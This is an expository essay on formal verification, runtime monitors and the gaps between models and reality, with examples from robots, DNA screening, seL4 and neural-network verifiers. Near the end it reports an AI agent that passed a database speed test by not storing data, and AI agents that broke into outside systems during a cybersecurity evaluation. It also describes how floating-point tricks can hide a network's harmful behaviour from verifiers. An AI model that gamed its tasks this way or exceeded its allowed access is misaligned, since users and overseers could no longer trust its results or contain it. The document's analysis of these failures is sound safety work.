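*ModelPlex*, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, turns a verified model into a program that checks the real system against that model. The method derives a formula from the model that relates two successive measurements, and proves that the model permits any step whose measurements satisfy the formula. As long as every pair of measurements passes, the safety theorem covers what has happened so far.

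For the car that follows another at 20 m/s, the monitor measures the front car's speed ten times a second. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it can lose at most 0.8 m/s between measurements, so the monitor raises an alarm if the speed drops by more. The monitor also uses similar formulas to check whether a command is one that the verified controller could have chosen, and whether the system would remain safe until the next check despite small disturbances.

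Measurement error makes the check less reliable. If each speed reading may be off by 0.2 m/s, a permitted drop of 0.8 m/s can look like 1.2 m/s. Raising the threshold to 1.2 m/s prevents false alarms, but even braking at 16 m/s² might go unnoticed for one interval. Comparing readings half a second apart solves this problem, but delays detection by half a second. The threshold becomes 4.4 m/s, while braking at 12 m/s² produces an apparent drop of at least 5.6 m/s.

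*Slow Down, Move Over* describes monitors, derived from its formal model of RSS, that measure how well the model agrees with a simulation of the cars. Counterexamples from the simulation then help to correct the model. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) sets out a larger programme, run by the British research agency ARIA, to make formal verification much cheaper with the help of AI. It also includes monitors that compare observations with the mathematical model of the surroundings. In some of its systems, engineers certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

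### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Robots that work from camera images often use a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. The model has no written limits for a monitor to check, but it relies on an unwritten assumption that the current situation resembles its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show what can happen when this assumption is false. The training data for a simulated car never showed it entering a forbidden region. The network predicted that a car driving into that region would jump to a safe place, so a safety filter that relied on the prediction would have allowed the car to drive in.

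Seo and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

1. They train several networks to make the same prediction. The networks tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones.
2. They choose a threshold above which disagreement counts as unfamiliarity.
3. They treat predicted steps above the threshold as failures, and compute a filter that overrides the robot's actions early enough to avoid both these and the known failures.

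They set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses recordings kept out of the training. Suppose there are 99 of these, and each gets a score, a level that nearly all of its disagreement values stay below. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold is the 95th-smallest score. If a new recording comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%.

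This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but no similar guarantee limits missed hazards in unfamiliar ones, because the developers have no examples of these to calibrate with. Experiments have to measure how many hazards the filter catches. In one test with the simulated car, it correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, it correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states.

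In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each version from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar steps | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
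| The same, with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The cruder measure does not distinguish ignorance from ordinary randomness, so the filter intervenes more often and leaves many more tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues also ran tests on a real robot arm that removed blocks from a Jenga tower. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, the filter that avoided both known failures and unfamiliar steps prevented more collapses than the one that avoided only known failures.

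A 20% failure rate is much better than 41%, but still far too high for a machine near people. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter doesn't guarantee safety. They also assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation, which excludes many of the events that hazard lists miss.

### A number for the remaining risk

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to include doubts about a world model in the guarantee. Suppose a policy is provably safe for n steps relative to the model, and the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

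(1 − ε)ⁿ

The proof applies if the model is right about all n steps. The model is right about the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, and if it has been right so far, it is right about the next step with at least the same probability. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the proof applies with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The second stage of this argument requires ε to bound the probability of an error *given that none has happened yet*. If ε bounds only the overall error rate at each step, the errors could all fall in different runs, and the guaranteed probability of an error-free run drops to 1 − nε.

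For ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 steps, the formula gives about 37%, and the weaker version gives zero. A robot that makes ten decisions a second completes 10,000 steps in 17 minutes. ε would have to be about 10⁻⁶ to reach 99% over that time, and about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to reach it over a working year of 4,000 hours.

The 37% figure is a lower limit, so the chance of an accident may be lower than 63%. Most errors in a model are harmless, and a monitor can catch some of the others. If it caught nine out of ten errors early enough to bring the robot to safety, the effective ε in the first example would fall to 10⁻⁵ and the limit would rise to about 90%.

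### Unknown error rates and late alarms

The formula is only as accurate as its value of ε, which nobody knows for events missing from the model and which is hard to measure by testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if an accident has probability p per hour, a test of 1/p hours has at least a 13% chance of passing without one (about 37% for small p). They calculate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to support a claim of one fatality in a billion hours, and would have to start again after any change to its planning software. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because a simulator that is accurate for one way of driving may be wrong for another.

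For the robot's target of 7 × 10⁻¹¹, about 1.2 million hours without an error would give 95% confidence that the robot meets it. A fleet of 1,000 robots would accumulate those hours in under four months, but only after release, and the hours would count as evidence only if someone noticed every error. The error rate can also change. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

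Stating the assumptions makes part of ε measurable. Researchers can record how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s² or how often people run out of a doorway, but not the frequency of events they haven't thought to look for. A developer who reports a single ε has combined a measurement with a guess, and the guess may be the larger part. This is one source of the wider dispute over guaranteed safe AI. The formula still shows how small ε must be, which is often enough to reveal that a claim goes beyond its evidence.

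A separate weakness of monitors is that they detect only violations that affect something they measure, and sometimes detect them too late. Suppose a person runs out of the doorway at 4 m/s while the robot is passing at 1.4 m/s. Even if the monitor detects the excess speed as soon as the person comes into view, the robot needs half a second to react, and the two collide less than 0.1 s after it starts to brake. In the two-car example, by contrast, an alarm after half a second is early enough, provided the rear car can brake a little harder than planned.

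A wet floor causes a different kind of delay. It violates the assumption about braking, but the robot can measure its braking only by braking, and it may not do so until someone is in front of it. Designers can have the robot test its brakes briefly before each doorway, early enough that it can still slow down if the result is bad. Any assumption about a capacity that a machine rarely uses needs a test like this, or the monitor will have nothing to measure until an emergency. Even a timely alarm helps only if the machine can respond safely, and stopping isn't always safe.

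### Making an assumption true

Designers can also change the surroundings so that the assumption holds. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate world models by hand where the operating environment is "known or controllable". At the blind doorway, the building's owner could fit a lock that keeps the door shut whenever the robot is near. The assumption that nobody steps out would then be much like the airline's assumption about its own timetable, because the people who make the assumption also control whether it is true.

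A barrier works regardless of the cause. The lock stops people whether they are walking, running or pushing a trolley, so the designers don't have to list these cases. They do have to assume that the lock works, but engineers can estimate how often locks fail by testing a thousand of them in a laboratory, whereas the rate of human behaviour is unknown.

The lock may also bring a new hazard. In a fire the door has to open whatever the robot is doing, and people leaving a burning building are likely to run. The assumption would then fail in conditions that the 1.5 m/s speed limit doesn't cover. The designers could connect the fire alarm to the robot so that the robot stops before the door unlocks, but they would have to anticipate fires to do so.

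On public roads, engineers control much less. A fence along a motorway keeps out most pedestrians and animals, but a law that lets developers assume the car in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s² doesn't limit how hard that car can brake. The law helps decide who is to blame after a crash, while the probability of a crash depends on how people actually drive.

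## Which errors each approach makes and what they cost

Default closure has so far produced missed hazards, and sound over-approximation has produced false alarms. However, either approach can err towards danger or caution, depending on what it closes or enlarges. Default closure is cautious when the list contains permitted actions, and over-approximation is dangerous when someone relies on one of the extra possibilities it allows.

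### Lists of hazards and lists of permitted actions

A machine that makes DNA might receive an order for a sequence nobody has studied. If its database lists hazardous sequences, Reiter's closed-world assumption implies that the new sequence is not hazardous, and the machine makes it. The machine would refuse the order if the database listed approved sequences instead, because the same assumption would then imply that the new sequence is not approved.

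Computer security experts have long recommended listing what is permitted and denying all other access. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle *fail-safe defaults* and credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that the designers of a large system will inevitably think too little about some of the objects in it, and that refusing access is the safer default for those. Mistakes are also found sooner, because a user soon runs into a refusal if the designers forget to permit something, whereas a system that should have forbidden something may work normally for years with the gap still open.

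Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, applies the idea to DNA in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. A critic had objected that nobody can calculate which sequences would harm people. Omohundro replies that his proposal doesn't require this, because a biosafety board could whitelist safe sequences. The proof would only have to show that a synthesis machine cannot make anything else, even if a powerful AI tries to make it do so. It would then be a proof about a machine that people designed rather than about human biology. But the whitelist protects people only if every synthesis machine enforces it, and Omohundro notes that today's machines let anybody make anything.

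Existing screening mostly works from hazard lists, which raise few false alarms. SecureDNA, a system that compares DNA orders with a database of hazardous fragments, leaves out any fragment that also occurs in a known harmless sequence, and its developers project about one false alarm in all of 2030. The weakness of hazard lists is that they miss hazards. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the think tank CSIS expects list-based screening to miss future AI-generated sequences that don't match known agents, and points out that the US government's list of regulated agents and toxins has only 63 entries. Allowing only approved sequences would stop those sequences, along with every harmless new sequence that the board hadn't yet considered.

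With an approved list, the board still has to make the difficult judgement. If the board approves a sequence because it resembles no known pathogen, it has applied default closure to hazards, and the mistake carries over to every machine that uses the list. The board also has to consider combinations, because someone might join several harmless fragments into a harmful whole.

### May and must

Over-approximation is also reliable for some claims and not others. A proof that the robot never hits anyone carries over to reality because the model includes every real behaviour. But a proof that something *can* happen needs only one behaviour, and that may be one the model includes but the real robot lacks.

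Suppose a cautious model of the robot's corridor allows the fire door to be either locked or unlocked. In some of the model's behaviours, the door is unlocked and the robot drives out through it. A designer who concludes that the robot can always leave the corridor this way is relying on the door being unlocked, which the model allows only because nobody ruled it out.

Program analysts therefore distinguish a *may* analysis, which finds what could be true in some run of a program, from a *must* analysis, which finds what is true in every run. Kanvar and Khedker (2015), in *Heap Abstractions for Static Analysis*, explain the difference with a program that has four pointers. A pointer normally holds the location of some data, but it can also be *null*, meaning that it points to nothing, and a program that follows a null pointer usually crashes. At one point in their program, the four pointers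 behave as follows:

| Pointer | In actual runs | On a list of pointers that may be null | On a list of pointers that must be null |
|---|---|---|---|
| x.g | always null | has to appear | may appear |
| y.g | always null | has to appear | may appear |
| y.f | null in some runs | has to appear | must not appear |
| x.f | never null | may appear, as a false alarm | must not appear |

An engineer who wants to prevent crashes needs the "may" list, which can safely include extra entries. A compiler that deletes code because a pointer is always null needs the "must" list, which can safely omit entries but not include extra ones. Adding y.f to both lists would correct the "may" list but make the "must" list wrong.

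A tool should therefore be called sound only with respect to a stated claim. Yannis Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, writes in his lecture slides that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". A verifier is sound if every program it declares correct is correct. Used as a bug finder, the same tool reports every faulty program, though it may also report some correct ones.

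In a safety proof, the direction of approximation matters most when the argument relies on helpful events. Proving that no person ever comes closer than the stopping distance requires a generous estimate of how people might move, but proving that the operator will press the stop button within two seconds requires a cautious estimate of what the operator can be trusted to do. If designers assume that every helpful event in their model is available, their over-approximation can make an unsafe system appear safe.

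### When someone discovers a new hazard

The two approaches also differ in how a newly discovered hazard affects a finished proof. Suppose one team assumed that a robot brakes at 2 m/s² because nothing on their list of hazards would reduce its braking, while a second team allowed any deceleration of at least 1 m/s². Both teams proved that the robot can stop for a stationary crate when it drives at 2 m/s, and then learned that cleaners mop the corridor.

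The first team has to withdraw its conclusion because default closure is non-monotonic. If it has robots in a thousand buildings, it has to withdraw the conclusion for all of them until someone has checked the floors. The second team measures the braking on a wet floor. If the result is 1.3 m/s², the proof already covers it. If it is 0.8 m/s², the theorem is still true but no longer applies to this corridor, so the second team also has to stop relying on it.

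To get this robustness, the second team's robot must always have a clear gap of 3 m, while the first team's needs only 2 m. The extra metre is wasted whenever the floor is dry.

### What one missed hazard is worth in refusals

Bertrand Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* gives the usual view that false alarms are generally less damaging than missed errors. How much less damaging each false alarm must be to justify accepting them depends on how many there are.

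Consider an illustrative case in which a system proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 would do harm. One checker works from a hazard list and the other over-approximates:

| | Hazard list | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions passed | 10 | 0 |
| Safe actions refused | 0 | 5,940 |
| All refusals | 90 | 6,040 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 100% | 1.7% |

The first checker allows 10 harmful actions, and the second, which over-approximates, refuses 5,940 safe ones. Over-approximation is therefore the better choice if allowing one harmful action is worse than refusing 594 safe ones.

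If a refusal takes a minute of someone's time, 594 refusals take about ten hours, and almost any injury is worse than that. But refusals can do more harm than wasting time. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann suggests that one could model every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any of them could let it in. She accepts that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. If each refusal deprives patients of a treatment, preventing a small accident isn't worth 594 refusals, although preventing a pandemic would be.

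The break-even point also depends on how common harmful actions are. If p is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, m the share of those that the first checker misses, and f the share of safe actions that the second checker refuses, over-approximation is cheaper when

H/R > f(1 − p) / (mp)

In the example, f is 0.6, m is 0.1 and p is 0.01, which gives 594. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were harmful and the checkers' error rates stayed the same, the first checker would miss one harmful action and the second would refuse 5,994 safe ones. One harm would then have to be worse than 5,994 refusals for the second checker to be the better choice.

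In practice, nobody knows m. The log records every refusal, so a reviewer can count the unnecessary ones. The ten harmful actions that got through become visible only when the harm occurs, and perhaps not even then. An organisation that compares the two checkers using its own records will therefore tend to underestimate the harm that the hazard list allows.

### How false alarms lead to missed hazards

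The calculation assumes that people respect the refusals. They may not if more than 98% of the refusals are mistaken. Suppose operators override a share q of the second checker's refusals without examining them closely enough to tell the good from the bad. Then 100q harmful actions get through:

| Share of refusals overridden | Harmful actions passed | Safe actions refused | Break-even cost of one harm |
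|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5,940 | 594 refusals |
| 5% | 5 | 5,643 | about 1,129 refusals |
| 10% | 10 | 5,346 | none |

At 10%, the cautious checker allows as many harmful actions as the hazard list does and still refuses over 5,000 safe ones, so it is the worse choice no matter how severe the harm is.

Programmers have decades of experience with tools that raise too many alarms. Studies reviewed in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) found that false alarms are a key reason developers distrust or avoid such tools. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a survey in which Maria Christakis and Christian Bird asked developers at Microsoft what they wanted from program analysis. The developers would accept some missed errors in return for far fewer false alarms, the opposite of Meyer's preference.

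The time needed to check alarms makes this attitude understandable. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 alarms from an analyser that the Chinese technology company Tencent uses on its advertising software. Only 105 pointed to real bugs. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to inspect each alarm, so checking the 328 false ones once would take 55 to 109 hours. The paper also cites earlier studies in which two leading open-source analysers had false-alarm rates above 95% for null-pointer errors in large projects such as the Linux kernel, so the 98% in the example is plausible.

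Developers can also silence a warning permanently by adding a suppression, a note in the code. They do this because of false alarms, but also because of unclear messages, badly configured tools and code that belongs to someone else. A suppression can stay in the code after the reason for it is gone and hide a real problem that appears later. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, recommend making developers aware of useless suppressions and of the risk of hiding warnings by accident.

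Acting on every alarm isn't safe either. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an analyser that reported part of a program as unused and recommended deleting it. The program needed that part, so deleting it would have broken working code. A later version of the analyser treats the case as a false alarm.

This evidence shows more clearly how developers react to alarms than how many real errors they miss as a result. To guard against careless dismissals, Tencent has a second reviewer check every alarm that a developer has judged to be false. This makes it less likely that a real bug is missed, but roughly doubles the work each false alarm causes.

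Du and colleagues also tested whether language models could sort the alarms. The best methods combined a model with further program analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, which would leave 7 to 20 of the 328. Across all the methods, checking an alarm took at most about two minutes on average and cost no more than 12 cents. The filters kept most of the real bugs but had trouble with long code and complicated chains of conditions. They remove an alarm when a model judges it false, whereas refinement removes one only after proving it impossible. If a filter discards a real alarm, the combined system misses a hazard even though the original analysis was sound.

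### Deliberate gaps in practical tools

Toolmakers often give up soundness to avoid large numbers of alarms. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) report in *In Defense of Soundiness* that they know of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that doesn't make some unsound choices on purpose. They call a tool *soundy* if it over-approximates most features of a programming language but deliberately ignores a few that experts know to be difficult.

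One such feature is JavaScript's "eval" command, which runs a piece of text as program code. The program may assemble that text while running, so an analyser often cannot determine what it will be. Allowing for every possible effect would make most proofs impossible, as it would for any code unavailable to the analyser. A practical analyser that otherwise over-approximates may instead use default closure here, treating the command as doing nothing unless it can work out the text in advance.

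Livshits and colleagues defend tools that ignore some language features, because many uses don't need soundness. A programmer loses little if an autocomplete tool misses a suggestion. But they object to how toolmakers report these gaps. Very few large JavaScript programs avoid "eval", so a guarantee that is "sound except for eval" may exclude nearly every program that anyone wants to check. They therefore ask researchers to state which features a tool ignores and to measure how much this matters for the programs they test.

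Astrée keeps the number of alarms down by rejecting programs with certain features, such as recursion. An engineer whose program uses one of these features finds out at once, whereas an analyser that silently skips a difficult feature may report that the program is free of errors.

### Gaps nobody had documented

When toolmakers document a gap, users can check whether it matters to them, much as they can with a stated assumption. Some gaps are unknown even to a tool's builders. In *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques*, Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2020) searched for such gaps in tools that check whether phone apps leak private data. They inserted small leaks at many places in real apps, ran the tools, and investigated the leaks the tools missed.

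Ami and colleagues found 13 undocumented flaws in FlowDroid, one of the best-known tools of this kind, and 12 more in two others, Argus and HornDroid. FlowDroid didn't handle "fragments", for example, which are a standard building block of Android apps. More than 90% of the most popular apps use fragments, so the tool could miss leaks in almost any of them. Researchers had used or extended FlowDroid in at least 13 other tools without mentioning this limitation. Ami and colleagues also found that flaws could return in later versions after developers had fixed them.

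Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz (2018), in *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers*, looked for errors by comparing six analysers. They took correct programs, added a claim such as "this variable is never 13", and ran each analyser on the result. If most analysers found that the claim could fail but one reported it as proved, that one was probably unsound. After testing about 26,000 programs, they had found soundness or precision problems in four of the six.

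One of the programs counted from 0 up to 100,000. A verifier called SMACK wrongly reported that the counter was never 13. Its developers explained that SMACK replaced large numbers with small ones to make the programs in a verification competition easier to handle. It had replaced 100,000 with 10, so the counter stopped before it reached 13. Klinger and colleagues also added the claim that the counter is not 10 at the end. This is true of the real program, but the same substitution made SMACK report an error. Because SMACK analysed an altered program, it could both miss real errors and report false ones.

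Comparing tools cannot reveal a gap that all of them share. Ami and colleagues found 25 flaws, each in more than one tool, including tools that had no code in common. Running a second analyser may therefore provide much less protection than it appears to.

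## Whether over-approximation covers events the model cannot express

An analyser can allow for every behaviour the model describes and still omit everything the model has no variable for, so making it more cautious doesn't fill gaps in the model's vocabulary. Critics of formal verification therefore argue that sound over-approximation also makes a closed-world assumption, that nothing outside the vocabulary affects the result.

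### What soundness compares

The soundness proof for the loop that adds 2 to x compares two descriptions of the program, one with x's exact values and one with intervals. Neither description includes the computer's temperature or power supply, so the proof doesn't cover what happens if a memory chip overheats and changes x.

A state in a robot's model is only a list of values for the modelled variables, whereas a real robot also has tyres, a battery and a floor underneath it. To apply a proof about the model to the robot, designers have to translate real states into the model's terms and then show that the model covers every change that can really occur, which they can't do by examining the model alone.

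### When designers can safely omit a variable

Let x stand for the variables a model tracks, such as the positions and speeds of a robot and a person. Let w stand for everything the model omits, such as how wet the floor is. A real step changes both, from (x, w) to (x′, w′), while the model has only a set M of permitted changes from x to x′. If the model covers all the starting states, it covers every real behaviour exactly when

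(x, x′) ∈ M for every real step (x, w) → (x′, w′) from a reachable state.

If this condition holds, the model contains every real behaviour, because it permits the change in x at every step. If any reachable step changes x in a way that M excludes, the model lacks every behaviour containing that step, so a proof about the model doesn't apply to them. The system may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

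Designers can therefore omit w only if the model already allows every effect that w could have on x. For example, a low enough limit on braking covers water, worn tyres and heavy loads, even if none of them appears in the model.

A second condition is that the tracked variables must be able to describe every harm the designers want to rule out. Suppose the robot's battery catches fire while the robot is parked next to someone. The person gets burned, even though the positions and speeds change only in ways the model allows and the proof that the robot never touches anyone while moving is still correct.

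### The blind doorway on a wet floor

The proof that the robot can pass the blind doorway at 1.4 m/s covers every way a person could walk at up to 1.5 m/s, but it assumes the robot always brakes at 2 m/s². Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the corridor and the braking falls to 0.5 m/s².

| Robot at 1.4 m/s, person at 1.5 m/s | Dry floor, braking at 2 m/s² | Wet floor, braking at 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
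| Stopping time | 1.2 s | 3.3 s |
| Distance the robot covers | 1.19 m | 2.66 m |
| Distance the person covers | 1.80 m | 4.95 m |
| Gap needed | 2.99 m | 7.61 m |

The robot has only 3 m of the roughly 7.6 m it needs to stop in time. If the person keeps walking towards it, they collide about 0.6 s after the robot starts to brake, while it is still moving at 1.1 m/s. On this floor, the robot could stop in time only for someone approaching at 0.1 m/s or less.

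The error is a violation of the condition on steps. In the first tenth of a second of braking, the model permits only one change in the robot's speed, from 1.4 to 1.2 m/s, but on the wet floor the speed falls only to 1.35 m/s. If the designers had allowed any braking of at least 0.5 m/s², the proof would have covered the wet floor, but the highest speed they could prove safe would have been about 0.55 m/s.

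### seL4, Spectre and Rowhammer

Something similar happened to seL4, one of the best-known verified programs. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code meets its specification, on the stated assumption that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

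Later proofs showed that seL4 can stop one program from reading or altering another's data without permission. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that these proofs do not model time, so they do not cover *timing channels*, in which the timing of visible events depends on secret information.

Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, uses such channels. Modern processors guess what a program will do next and compute ahead. After a wrong guess, the processor discards the results, so the program's variables have the correct values. But some of the data it fetched may remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out a secret by measuring which data arrive quickly. As with the battery fire, the harm involves a quantity that the model lacks.

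Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, is more like the wet floor. In many memory chips, rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of cells can change bits in neighbouring rows. A program can use this to alter memory it has no permission to write to. A model of the kernel includes memory, but in the model, memory changes only when something writes to it.

Neither attack refutes the theorem about seL4. Rowhammer violates the assumption that the hardware is correct. Spectre may not violate even that assumption, since a processor's manual specifies what its instructions compute but generally not how long they take. Readers could learn from the stated assumption that the proof depended on the hardware, but not which hardware problems to look for.

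*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) proposes adding a very simplified description of the hardware that programs share, then proving that the kernel prevents timing channels on any processor that meets certain conditions. The proposal models time but not power use, temperature, sound or electromagnetic radiation, which can also leak secrets. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) continues this work.

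### Bugs at the edges of verified distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network, and its protocols are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Through code review and testing they found 16 bugs:

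| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | A duplicated message could make a system carry out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |

Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could prevent users of the receiving server from ever seeing an update, and a duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data. In Verdi, a user could hide a command inside a request, after which the system returned wrong values for other data.

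The proofs were effective for the parts of the systems they covered. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol errors, but found none, whereas even mature unverified systems have many. All 16 bugs they found were in parts that the proofs assumed were correct, typically only a few hundred lines of code.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the study concentrated on source code, so it may have missed problems elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Some of the bugs also involved events that the developers could have modeled. Engineers have known how to model lost and duplicated messages for decades, but Chapar's developers made an assumption that their own network code violated.

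### Neural networks and rounded arithmetic

*Floating-point* numbers have a limited number of digits, so a computer has to round after each operation, and many neural-network verifiers ignore this rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 but comes out as 0 in the common 32-bit format. Subtracting before adding gives the right answer, so the result can depend on the order of operations.

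Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to defeat the verifier MIPVerify, which is meant to prove that no small change to an image alters how a network classifies it. Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image until MIPVerify could only just prove this, then searched for a small change that would alter the classification because of rounding. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a change that MIPVerify had ruled out.

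When Jia and Rinard tested CROWN, a verifier that over-approximates, it could not verify any of the borderline images in their dataset, so it gave no false guarantees about them. Its over-approximation of the network happened to cover the rounding that its model omitted. But Jia and Rinard also designed a network for which CROWN did give a false guarantee.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how far accidental protection extends. He used a *certifier*, a program that guarantees the classification of individual images, whose own code had been through formal verification. Let m be the score by which the network's chosen class leads a rival, ε the largest allowed change to the image, and L a limit on how much the lead can change per unit of change in the image. The certifier approves the image if, for every rival,

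m > L·ε

For three ordinary networks and the usual values of ε, Murray found no false guarantees for test images. He then modified the network that recognises handwritten digits by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but it makes the rounding error in floating-point arithmetic about a million times larger.

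The modified network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. Murray found that at least 24 of these guarantees were false. Similar changes to the other two networks produced at least 204 and 370 false guarantees. The certifier couldn't distinguish the dangerous networks from the ordinary ones because almost all of the difference between them was in a quantity it ignored.

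Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier the team tested. An attacker who knows where a network will run can therefore hide harmful behaviour from a verifier that examines only the exact-arithmetic version.

Murray's repair adds a term D to the certifier's condition:

m > L·ε + D

D is an upper bound on how far rounding can shift the network's outputs for any image within the allowed change. The variable left out of the model then meets the condition for omission, because the check allows for every effect rounding could have. The new certifier rejected every false guarantee Murray had found. The share of images it approved fell by 27.2 percentage points on one model but only slightly on the other five. With 16-bit numbers, it approved no images.

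This repair also has limits. Murray's theorem assumes standard rounding and doesn't cover some specialised hardware, and he hasn't verified the program that runs the new check. A certifier can also make numerical errors. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a common way of calculating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and can produce a false guarantee. Methods that approach it from above avoid this.

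Another option is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose tools on 912 problems. In one setting, ESBMC answered 162, all correctly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another, PeSCo, wrongly accepted 10 faulty cases. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) adds that engineers can verify floating-point behaviour only if they know the order of the operations, which can vary when a processor performs many of them in parallel.

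### Smith's argument about models

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, explained the general problem decades before these cases in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The paper starts with a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when an American warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers hadn't predicted. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

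Smith argues that a proof of the warning program would probably not have revealed the problem. Programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model, and the proof shows that the program matches the specification. It doesn't cover how the model relates to the world, and Smith says no theory of that relationship exists. He therefore wants computer scientists to call such a result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

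A specification can also fail to express what its author wants. Smith imagines a program that must find two numbers with a given product. For 14, the author expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. If the author adds that neither number may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, similarly argues in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, a proof that a program meets its requirements addresses only a minor cause of these accidents.

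### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems in Smith's examples. The unwanted factors belong to the *requirement gap*, the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The moon belongs to the *model gap*, the difference between a program's surroundings and the model of them.

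Both gaps can occur together. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a database. It made the database about six times faster in tests by not storing the data at all. The test values were predictable, so the program could generate them again on demand. The requirements didn't state that the database had to keep arbitrary values supplied by users, and the tests didn't contain such values. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into outside systems because the evaluators had wrongly assumed that the test environment was isolated.

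Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify either gap as closed in a changing world. For the model gap, they consider three ways of trying:

- *Reasoning within the model.* The question is whether the model omits anything important, and the model contains no information about what it omits.
- *Enlarging the model.* The same question then applies to the larger model.
- *Testing in the real world.* Many conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and new ones may appear later.

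The requirement gap is hard to close because people can't state everything they want, and often discover what they want only when they see a product behave badly. Asking them to judge every possible behaviour in advance would require a complete model of the world.

Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions for narrowly defined tasks. An 8-bit adder circuit, for example, adds two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by 256. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so engineers can state the requirement exactly and cover every case. But this closes the gaps only for the adder's logic, and both may open again if the circuit also has to be fast or work in the heat.

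Their argument is convincing as an objection to claims of certainty, but it doesn't show how large either gap is. It applies equally to a robot in a locked warehouse with a carefully tested floor and to one on a city street. Engineers need measurements and experience to compare the risk in these places.

### How far the objection goes

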